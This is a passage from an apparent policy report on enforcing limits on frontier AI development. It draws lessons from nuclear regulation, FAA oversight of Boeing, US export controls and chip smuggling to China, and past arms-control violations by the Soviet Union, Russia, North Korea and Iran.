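The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is an example of a well-funded inspection agency. It has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since 1978, normally at least two at each site. Federal rules require the plant's owner to give them office space and the same immediate access as a regular employee, and forbid staff to announce that an inspector is coming. Inspectors move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. In fiscal 2024 the NRC had about 2,800 staff and $944 million to oversee 94 operating reactors and carry out its other duties. That is roughly $10 million per reactor, about the same as CAISI's entire budget. Industry fees cover most of the NRC's costs.

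The NRC can also act fast. In March 1987 it learned that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty. Within about a week it ordered the plant to shut down, and the plant stayed shut for about two years. The lost output cost the owner far more than any fine the NRC could have imposed.

The NRC had the same powers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio but delayed using them. In late 2001 its staff suspected cracks in the fittings on top of the reactor and drafted an order to shut the plant by December 31. The owner objected, and the NRC let the plant run until February 16. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a hole more than six inches deep through the steel lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's cooling water. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant and a specific warning, but its inspector general concluded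 that it had delayed the shutdown largely to spare the owner the cost.

Nuclear plants are easier to inspect than AI companies in several ways. A reactor stays in one place and has fixed limits on temperature and pressure, while an AI company can spread its research over many data centres and change its methods every week. Engineers also broadly agree on how a reactor can fail, but there is no comparable agreement about frontier AI. Six more weeks of work might give an AI company in a close race a decisive advantage, which a utility doesn't get from running a reactor for that long, so the pressure on an official to delay action would probably be greater than it was at Davis-Besse.

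Inspecting the companies would be affordable. There are only about five leading developers, and placing 20 resident inspectors at each would cost about $46 million a year, based on IFP's figure for the cost per employee. It would be harder to find 100 people with the right skills.

### Delegated safety checks at Boeing

Aircraft makers have far more engineers than the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so it takes the cheaper approach of authorising some of their employees to check designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 45 FAA staff oversaw a unit of roughly 1,500 of these employees. By late 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

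Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. It contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. A House committee's 2020 report described how the checks on the plane had failed. Boeing employees had worried in 2013 that calling MCAS a new function would bring more scrutiny and pilot training, so they decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. A company under a research compute cap would have the same incentive to avoid scrutiny when it labelled a project as safety work. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure.

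The FAA also failed to act on its own evidence. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion, compared with a criminal penalty of $244 million.

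Delegation can work. The FAA has relied on it for decades, and over that time flying in the United States became very safe. It worked best where the FAA had detailed standards and enough experts to challenge the manufacturer's answers. AI regulators have neither, so letting companies classify their own research would give those companies more freedom than Boeing had.

The comparison also understates the difficulty because a breach of a pace limit may be harder to detect than an aircraft defect. The FAA certifies a finished aircraft before airlines carry passengers in it, and if it misses a defect that causes a crash, it soon finds out because crashes are public. A company that breaches a pace limit may cause no visible accident and simply finish a model some months early. If the regulator relied on the company's own staff to report the breach, it might not learn of it until the company announced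 the model.

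## US export controls on AI chips

The AI Office and CAISI are both new to frontier AI enforcement, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which like CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, has spent four years restricting the sale of AI chips to China. These export controls are the longest-running attempt by one country to slow another's frontier AI by law. China never agreed to them, and selling a smuggled AI chip inside China is legal. Most of the Chinese developers BIS wants to slow are beyond its reach, so it has to enforce the controls on the companies that make, sell and ship the chips.

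### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need a licence mainly by their total processing performance (TPP), a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at 4,800 and also covered some slower chips with high performance for their area.

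A company that wants to send a covered chip to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can refuse or set conditions. Until January 2026, BIS's policy was to refuse by default. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then allowed case-by-case approval for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200. Under the rule, the buyer must screen its remote customers, an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the exporter must list any remote users in China and seven other places.

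The controls also reach chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but it uses American equipment and software, which is enough under US rules to require a licence. Because chipmaking is concentrated, the US government can restrict nearly every serious buyer by regulating a few suppliers. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, which makes it harder for China to produce its own replacements for the restricted chips.

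### Four years of changing rules

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, a step that *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the think tank CSIS, called a landmark in US-China relations. The first version of the rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered a version of the H100 with slower links, the H800, that it could legally sell in China. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* concludes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put too much weight on link speed and underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, which ended sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed the even weaker H20 to fit the new rule.

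In April 2025 the Trump administration also stopped sales of the H20. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China had bought H20s with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s since early 2024, or roughly 45,000 every three months. During the three-month ban, smugglers sold chips equivalent to about 44,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's conversion of Financial Times figures. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of that smuggling would have happened anyway and the H20 is better at running models for customers than its raw speed implies. Still, the figures suggest that the ban reduced Chinese developers' computing power by much less than the loss of legal sales alone would have.

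That summer the administration allowed the H20 again in exchange for a 15% fee, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, but the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying it. In December President Trump also approved sales of the much stronger H200. IFP estimated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. An H200 is about as fast as an H100, so this one rule could let China legally buy more compute than Epoch AI thinks smugglers had delivered by the end of 2025.

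The administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that President Biden's officials had issued in January 2025. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule but did not formally repeal most of it until November 2026, so for 18 months exporters had to guess which parts still applied. A pace limit that depended on a president's discretion could change just as often, and a company that expected the limit to be dropped would have less reason to comply with it.

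### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also legally use chips they could not buy by renting them over the internet. Shipping an H100 to Shanghai required a licence, but renting one in Malaysia generally did not. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to close this gap (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*). The bill would let BIS regulate remote use directly.

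The administration acted first, with a rule that took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule regulates the chips going into a data centre instead of the rental of their compute. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million TPP of compute. That is about 760 H100s, which would need roughly 13 months to train a model with 10^25 FLOP. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is headquartered in the US.

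Separate data centres count together only if they are linked to work as one. An operator could therefore serve Chinese customers from several unconnected sites with 700 H100s each. This arrangement would be awkward for a large training run, whose chips must work closely together, but it would suit the many small experiments that make up much of AI research.

Politics shaped the timing of the rule. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. According to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chinese companies had been openly renting chips abroad for years, so the government could have acted sooner without better detection.

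### An agency with more cases than it can handle

BIS had $122 million for enforcement in fiscal 2026 and 299 enforcement positions, according to *FY27 BIS Budget* by its head, Kessler (2026). The money has to cover all exports with both civilian and military uses, not just AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, about 38 times BIS's yearly enforcement budget.

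The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025) reported about 150 criminal investigators and an average of 23 cases per field agent, compared with typically 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents who did similar work. It said this workload kept agents from addressing many potential violations. In Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025), a former senior agent said that many of his colleagues might be managing 30 cases at once and that complicated cases would take years. In the deterrence condition, this overload mostly lowers q, the chance of action on a detected breach.

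Most diversion happens after chips leave the United States, but BIS had only 12 officers overseas in 2025 and 25 by July 2026. Kessler asked Congress for 65, along with $301 million for enforcement and 669 positions. The bureau as a whole received $235 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, the House bill includes $450 million for it, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*, and the Senate bill includes $414.2 million, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

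Support for the bureau has been uneven. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, more than a tenth of BIS's budget, according to the Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. A few months later the White House asked Congress for the largest increase in the bureau's history. New agents take time to hire and train, so a regulator cannot easily recover from a cut even if its budget grows the next year.

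### How many chips smugglers have delivered

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China, about a third of all the AI compute in the country. The estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The estimate combines two methods. In the first, Epoch AI added up the diverted or missing chips reported in indictments and news investigations, and found almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up to 530,000 by assuming that between 10% and 80% of smuggling comes to light, most likely about 25%. The second method used the Chinese grey market, where reporters had found dozens of dealers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, and got 700,000.

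The rough agreement is reassuring because the two methods rely on mostly different assumptions, but both estimates are still very uncertain. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, since nobody knows the rate for chips. Earlier work by the think tank CNAS (2025) put the 2024 figure at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. It also drew on dealers' stock, including 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces.

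Customs records offer a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how countries treat goods in transit, but a sixfold gap is hard to explain that way.

Chips get past the controls by several routes. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, and found that Chinese universities had bought restricted chips as part of larger contracts. A CBS investigation, described in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026), found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold some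 of them to firms in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States needs no export licence, so chips taking this route pass the first point of control unchecked. BIS had already clarified in May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that exports to Chinese-headquartered companies need a licence even when the company's office is outside China, a requirement in force since November 2023.

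### Prosecutions, settlements and delays

BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Kessler. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports to a restricted Chinese company. Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides* (2026) put civil penalties in the first six and a half months of fiscal 2026 at just over $258 million, so this one settlement accounted for nearly all of them. The total is therefore a poor measure of how many violators BIS catches.

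In the largest AI chip case, prosecutors charged three people, including an executive of the server maker Supermicro, over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment alleges that $510 million of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. In October 2026 the Department of Justice announced another arrest in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Court records from five such prosecutions describe seemingly legitimate companies, transit through Southeast Asia and relabelled goods, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*.

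These cases took a long time compared with the pace of AI development. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million worth of computer* (2026) reported that the Californian, Greg Lui, allegedly exported his servers in 2023 and 2024, so his arrest came about two years after the last alleged shipments. Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, paid BIS $95 million in July 2025 for sales that had ended in 2021. In Gan's example, a country needs only 8.6 months to catch up with a rival that has paused. BIS wants the time limit for bringing cases extended from five years to ten, which would help it punish old violations but not stop new ones.

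BIS can interrupt a smuggling scheme before anyone is charged. Epoch AI notes that it stopped shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before the indictment. For a pace limit, stopping shipments matters more than a later fine because it keeps the chips away from the developer.

The fines may also be too small. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), BIS's enforcement chief, told Congress that the maximum fine, which is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000, whichever is higher, was not enough to deter violators. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, a markup of $50 to $100 on every $100 of chips. If the authorities caught a quarter of the shipments and always imposed the maximum fine of $200 per $100 of chips, the expected fine would be $50, equal to the smallest markup. Smugglers also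 risk prison and the seizure of their profits, but mainly if US prosecutors can reach them. A Chinese developer that buys the chips pays a higher price and faces no other penalty.

Punishing the manufacturer is also difficult, because most violations depend on what the seller knew. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. Gioino's *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (2026) reports that after 11 hours of questioning in Congress, Jensen Huang admitted some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said the company had not known. The chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called this "willful blindness", according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026). Under export rules, a seller who deliberately avoids the facts already counts as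 knowing them, so the dispute depends on evidence such as the warnings Nvidia received. A Republican senator has asked the Commerce Department for its letters to the company. Dille's *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced a larger export control programme the day before Huang testified.

### Chips that report their location

BIS could detect diversion sooner if it could regularly verify the location of chips. In the usual design, a trusted server sends a chip a request that can be answered only with a secret key stored in that chip, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 5 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 750 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. A smuggler cannot make a chip seem closer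 without copying the key, because delaying the reply only makes it seem farther away.

Such a check would improve on current inspections. Epoch AI describes a smuggled order, worth $120 million, that was large enough for Nvidia's staff to visit and confirm that the buyer had installed the equipment properly. A visit shows only where the chips are that day, but a daily check would reveal within a day or two that some had stopped responding. Investigators would still have to find out whether the missing chips were in China, broken or disconnected. With 23 cases per agent, they might not get to them for months.

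Location checks would not stop a company in Beijing from renting chips in Malaysia, because those chips would pass. They would also miss the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have already delivered. Critics worry that any remote reporting feature gives hackers a new way in. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software, so the technical obstacles are probably smaller than the political ones. The same checks could help governments count chips under a treaty.

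Congress has not yet required location checks on exported AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would make them mandatory. In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a group of export control bills, some on advanced chips, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). At the end of November, The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang's Nvidia comeback tour takes him to a hostile Congress* (2026) still described tracking rules as a possibility. In early December lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls for the annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). Any separate bill faces the same January 3 deadline as the FRONTIER Act.

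### Whether the controls slowed Chinese developers

Chinese developers have described the controls as a serious obstacle. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company but the ban on advanced chips was. In November 2026, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot, another leading Chinese developer, expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*).

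Moonshot's forecast supports both sides of the debate. It implies that a strict limit on compute would greatly slow a leading company, but also that the controls had not imposed such a limit by late 2026, because Moonshot could rent chips it could not buy. Moonshot also has some reason to exaggerate, since it wants to keep renting chips.

The overall shortage is easier to show. By Epoch AI's figures, smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute but only 3% of the world's, which puts China's total share at about 9%. That share would probably have been much larger if Chinese companies could have bought chips freely. Without smuggling, China would have had about a third less compute. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, this would have slowed software progress by about 17%, assuming the same number of researchers. This estimate is rough at best, because the formula describes research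 compute within a company, not a whole country's chips.

Chinese developers also found ways to use less compute. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 H800s, the chip Nvidia had designed to get around the first rule. In 2023, Huawei surprised US officials with a phone whose processor was made with a more advanced process than the controls were meant to allow. Huawei now makes AI chips as well, although a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many it can assemble.

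Distillation is another way around a limit on chips. A developer sends a stronger model, such as a leading American one, a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves much of the work of learning how to produce them. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and is not itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid using it to build competing models. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one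 factor among several.

Supporters of the controls can accept nearly all of this evidence. Smuggled and rented chips cost more and arrive less reliably than chips bought openly. American companies can copy published efficiency gains and apply them to far more chips. Distillation helps a company follow the leader much more than it helps the company overtake. On this view, the controls have kept China behind at the stage when compute matters most, and they would work better if Congress funded BIS properly and the president stopped granting exceptions.

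Opponents reply that the controls have given the US a lead of perhaps a year but will reduce its future leverage. Every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei, and the Chinese government's resistance to the H20 suggests it is willing to accept weaker chips for a while to build an independent industry. Once that industry can supply Chinese developers, the US will have lost its best means of slowing them. Nvidia would also have lost revenue that could have paid for research.

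The supporters have the better argument about the effect so far, because a country with about 9% of the world's AI compute would probably develop frontier AI faster if it had more. But nobody can observe how fast China would have advanced without the controls, so any figure for the delay depends on a model. The opponents' prediction about Chinese chips may still prove correct, which would affect how long the United States could rely on export controls to protect its lead while it limited its own companies.

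## What happened when arms control violations were found

Arms control treaties are the closest precedent for a pace limit between states because they bind governments that have accepted a limit, and some let inspectors check compliance. China, by contrast, never agreed to the US limits on its chip purchases. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that the debate over arms control treaties focused on catching violators and neglected what would happen to them afterwards. Even near-certain detection will not deter a government that expects its rivals to do nothing or expects to withstand their response.

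### Iklé's argument

A year earlier, in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), Iklé had listed four possible consequences for a violator. World opinion could turn against it, or the injured country could respond politically, rebuild the forces it would have had without the treaty, or go further than that. As Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Iklé thought world opinion was weak because "memory is so short". He also expected political and economic sanctions to fade, since the injured country might not want to endanger policies that mattered more.

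Military measures that only restored the balance would do little to deter cheating, because a cheater would gain if undetected and, if caught, would be no worse off than without a treaty. Iklé summed up the cheater's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured country had to be visibly ready to do more than restore the balance, even though this would mean higher defence spending and a sharper arms race.

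In Gan's model of an AI pause, the wronged country responds to cheating only by restarting its own AI development, without any further penalty. That is enough to deter cheating only because both countries value a shared pause (2.5) far more than a race (1.0). If one of them valued the pause at only 1.2, perhaps because it had joined under pressure, its gain from undetected cheating would rise from 0.7 to 2.0, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter it would rise from 32% to 91%. Historical evidence gives this worry some support. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) compared four long disputes and found that governments are more likely to violate agreements they were forced to accept.

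### A Soviet radar and a Russian missile

Only one of those four disputes ended peacefully with the violator back in compliance. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union build new early-warning radars only at the edge of their own territory, facing outward, because a large inland radar could help guide a nationwide missile defence. In July 1983 US intelligence found such a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. American satellites had missed the site for a year or more, although one of its buildings eventually stood 270 feet tall.

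Soviet officials claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. According to Koch and colleagues, former officials later said the government had known the site broke the treaty but had expected Washington to treat the violation as a technicality. A legal site further north stood on permafrost and would have cost much more. Expecting a weak response, the Soviet Union built a radar it could not hide.

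President Reagan's administration insisted that the Soviet Union demolish the radar, turned down several proposed trades, and refused to make any new promise to stay in the treaty until the Soviet Union had corrected the violation. President George H. W. Bush kept up the demand, and in September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. Getting that agreement took six years. The United States had time to wait because such radars take five to seven years to build, and this one never operated. Koch and colleagues credit American persistence but think the Soviet Union might have held out longer under a different leader.

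The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles under extensive on-site inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Under the treaty, the ban had no end date but inspections ended in May 2001, as The Foreign Service Journal (2020) noted.

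US intelligence concluded that Russia had secretly begun developing a banned missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains how Russia disguised the tests. Russia flew the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test looked legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

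American officials had noticed suspicious activity by 2008. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014, but Russia deployed the missile in December 2016. According to a 2019 Moscow Times article setting out the US case, American officials approached Russian officials more than thirty times, and technical experts met six times. Russia at first denied everything, then admitted that the missile existed but not that it could fly far enough to violate the treaty. The United States added economic measures and began research on its own missile in 2017, then left the treaty in August 2019, about eleven years after the first suspicions.

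The House Armed Services Committee's 2014 hearing, *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), took its subtitle from Iklé's article. Stephen Rademaker, a former arms control official, warned the committee that Moscow would welcome an American withdrawal, because Russia wanted to be rid of the treaty without taking the blame. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, pointed out that the United States had no comparable missile to deploy and that its allies would probably refuse to host one. Russia's missiles also threatened those allies much more than the United States. When the United States did withdraw, the Pentagon was free to build such missiles, and it tested one within weeks. But this was restoration in Iklé's sense, and it left Russia with its missiles and no legal limit on them.

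### The International Atomic Energy Agency

Washington and Moscow judged each other's compliance with these two treaties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a standing institution founded in 1957, checks most countries' nuclear promises. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the agency check their nuclear material. They declare what they hold, and inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared work.

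The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites cheaply. In recent years it has had roughly 280 inspectors and spent about €160 million a year on inspections, covering more than 1,300 sites in over 180 countries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget is about five times as large, but it checks the safety of reactors, which takes more work than accounting for their fuel.

The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot impose severe penalties itself. If inspectors find a breach, the director general reports it to a board of 35 countries, which can vote that the state is in non-compliance, cut off technical assistance and refer the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or authorise force, but this requires nine of its fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members. The United States and China are both permanent members, so either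 could block Council penalties against itself for breaking an AI agreement.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until April 1992, almost five years late. It then showed the IAEA less than 100 grams of plutonium, which it said came from a single batch of processing in 1990. Chemical analysis showed that the plutonium and the waste did not match, and the IAEA concluded that North Korea had processed fuel several times and must have made more plutonium than it had declared. Fischer (1997), in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*, adds that American satellite images revealed two undeclared buildings, apparently waste stores, that North Korea had disguised with trees.

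The inspectors had found the problem within months. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of the two buildings. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the NPT. On April 1 the agency's board found North Korea in breach and referred it to the Security Council. The Council responded on May 11, with China abstaining, but only invited North Korea to comply.

In May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made. The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea replied that sanctions would mean war. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and by October the two governments had signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion. The International Atomic Energy Agency could monitor the freeze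 but would have to wait at least five years to enter the suspect buildings.

The deal achieved a lot, although critics said it rewarded a violation. According to Fischer, North Korea had been due to finish a larger reactor in 1995 that could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, or 35 to 70 over seven years of operation.

The freeze ended after the United States announced in October 2002 that North Korea had admitted to a second, secret programme, based on enriched uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) records that North Korea began cutting the agency's seals on December 22 and ordered the inspectors out five days later. In January 2003 North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon on October 9, 2006, and has tested five more since. The Security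 Council imposed sanctions five days after the first test, but that was thirteen years after the board's finding, and North Korea already had the bomb.

### Iran

Iran's 2015 agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China limited how pure its enriched uranium could be and how much it could keep. In return, the other countries lifted many sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb if it broke the agreement, up from two or three months. The negotiators had chosen limits that left time to respond to a violation, and a limit on the pace of AI development would have to do the same.

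President Trump withdrew from the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restored US sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. A year later, Iran began openly exceeding them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. A country considering a pace limit with the United States could reasonably ask whether compliance would protect it after the next US election.

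On June 12, 2025, the IAEA board found Iran in non-compliance for the first time in almost 20 years, mainly because Iran had not explained nuclear material at undeclared sites. Iran announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan the same day. The agency planned to inspect the plant on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. Israel had prepared its attack long before the board voted, so the strikes were not a penalty for the board's finding.

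The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, but they also ended most inspections. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying in November 2026 that it did not know the Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the highly enriched uranium was still unaccounted for, and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. In terms of the deterrence condition, a very large penalty had greatly reduced p, the chance of detecting the next breach. Iran's ambassador to the agency said that blaming Iran for the lost inspections reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military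 threats* (2026), published by the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Western governments replied that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran also included an unusual procedure, known as snapback, for getting around the Security Council veto. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, but none could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September.

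Russia and China rejected the result and maintain that the UN measures ended under the nuclear deal (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The Security Council's sanctions committee was already paralysed when the IAEA board referred Iran to the Council on September 9, 2026, according to Kossaify (2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed a resolution to keep independent monitoring of the sanctions (Euronews, 2026, *Russia, China block US push to maintain UN oversight of Iran sanctions*). Snapback made the penalty legally automatic, but Russia and China could still refuse to help apply it.

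Diplomacy has not restored inspectors' access either. The United States and Iran fought again for more than three months in 2026, then signed a memorandum on June 14 that opened 60 days of talks, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). On December 7, the head of Iran's nuclear programme said that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran and that the country's leader had not authorised talks, according to Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026).

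### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and storing germ weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme.

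In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States asked for an explanation, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Several Western scientists found this plausible, and no other country had the right to inspect the site. The best evidence came ten years later, when Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain. He had run an institute in Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme. American and British leaders pressed Mikhail Gorbachev privately, but Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, when Boris Yeltsin was president.

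Russia, Britain and the United States then arranged visits to one another's laboratories, but the visits ended within a few years because Russia would not open its military sites. In 2001, Roberts still described Russian compliance as doubtful. He found few cases in which a violator returned to compliance without a change of regime.

This case resembles a secret breach of a pace limit more closely than the nuclear cases do. The banned activity was research, it took place in ordinary-looking laboratories, and much of it had a legitimate medical or defensive counterpart. Satellites could photograph the buildings but could not show what the scientists inside were trying to make. An insider could reveal that, which is a strong argument for protecting whistleblowers in AI companies, but a government cannot count on an insider defecting within months.

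### How often agreements hold

Historians write more about disputes than about compliance, so a list of famous violations makes arms control look worse than it is. Koch and colleagues admit that their sample contains only cases of non-compliance. The IAEA board has formally found just six countries in non-compliance, out of about 190 that have joined the NPT. Some of the others may have cheated undetected, and many never wanted nuclear weapons, so the figure does not measure how well inspections deter cheating. But it fits poorly with the view that states routinely break such promises.

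Some countries have gone further and disarmed. South Africa dismantled six nuclear weapons before joining the NPT in 1991, and later let the IAEA check its records and facilities. By 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes, under international inspection. Syria had hidden part of its arsenal, but most governments kept their promises.

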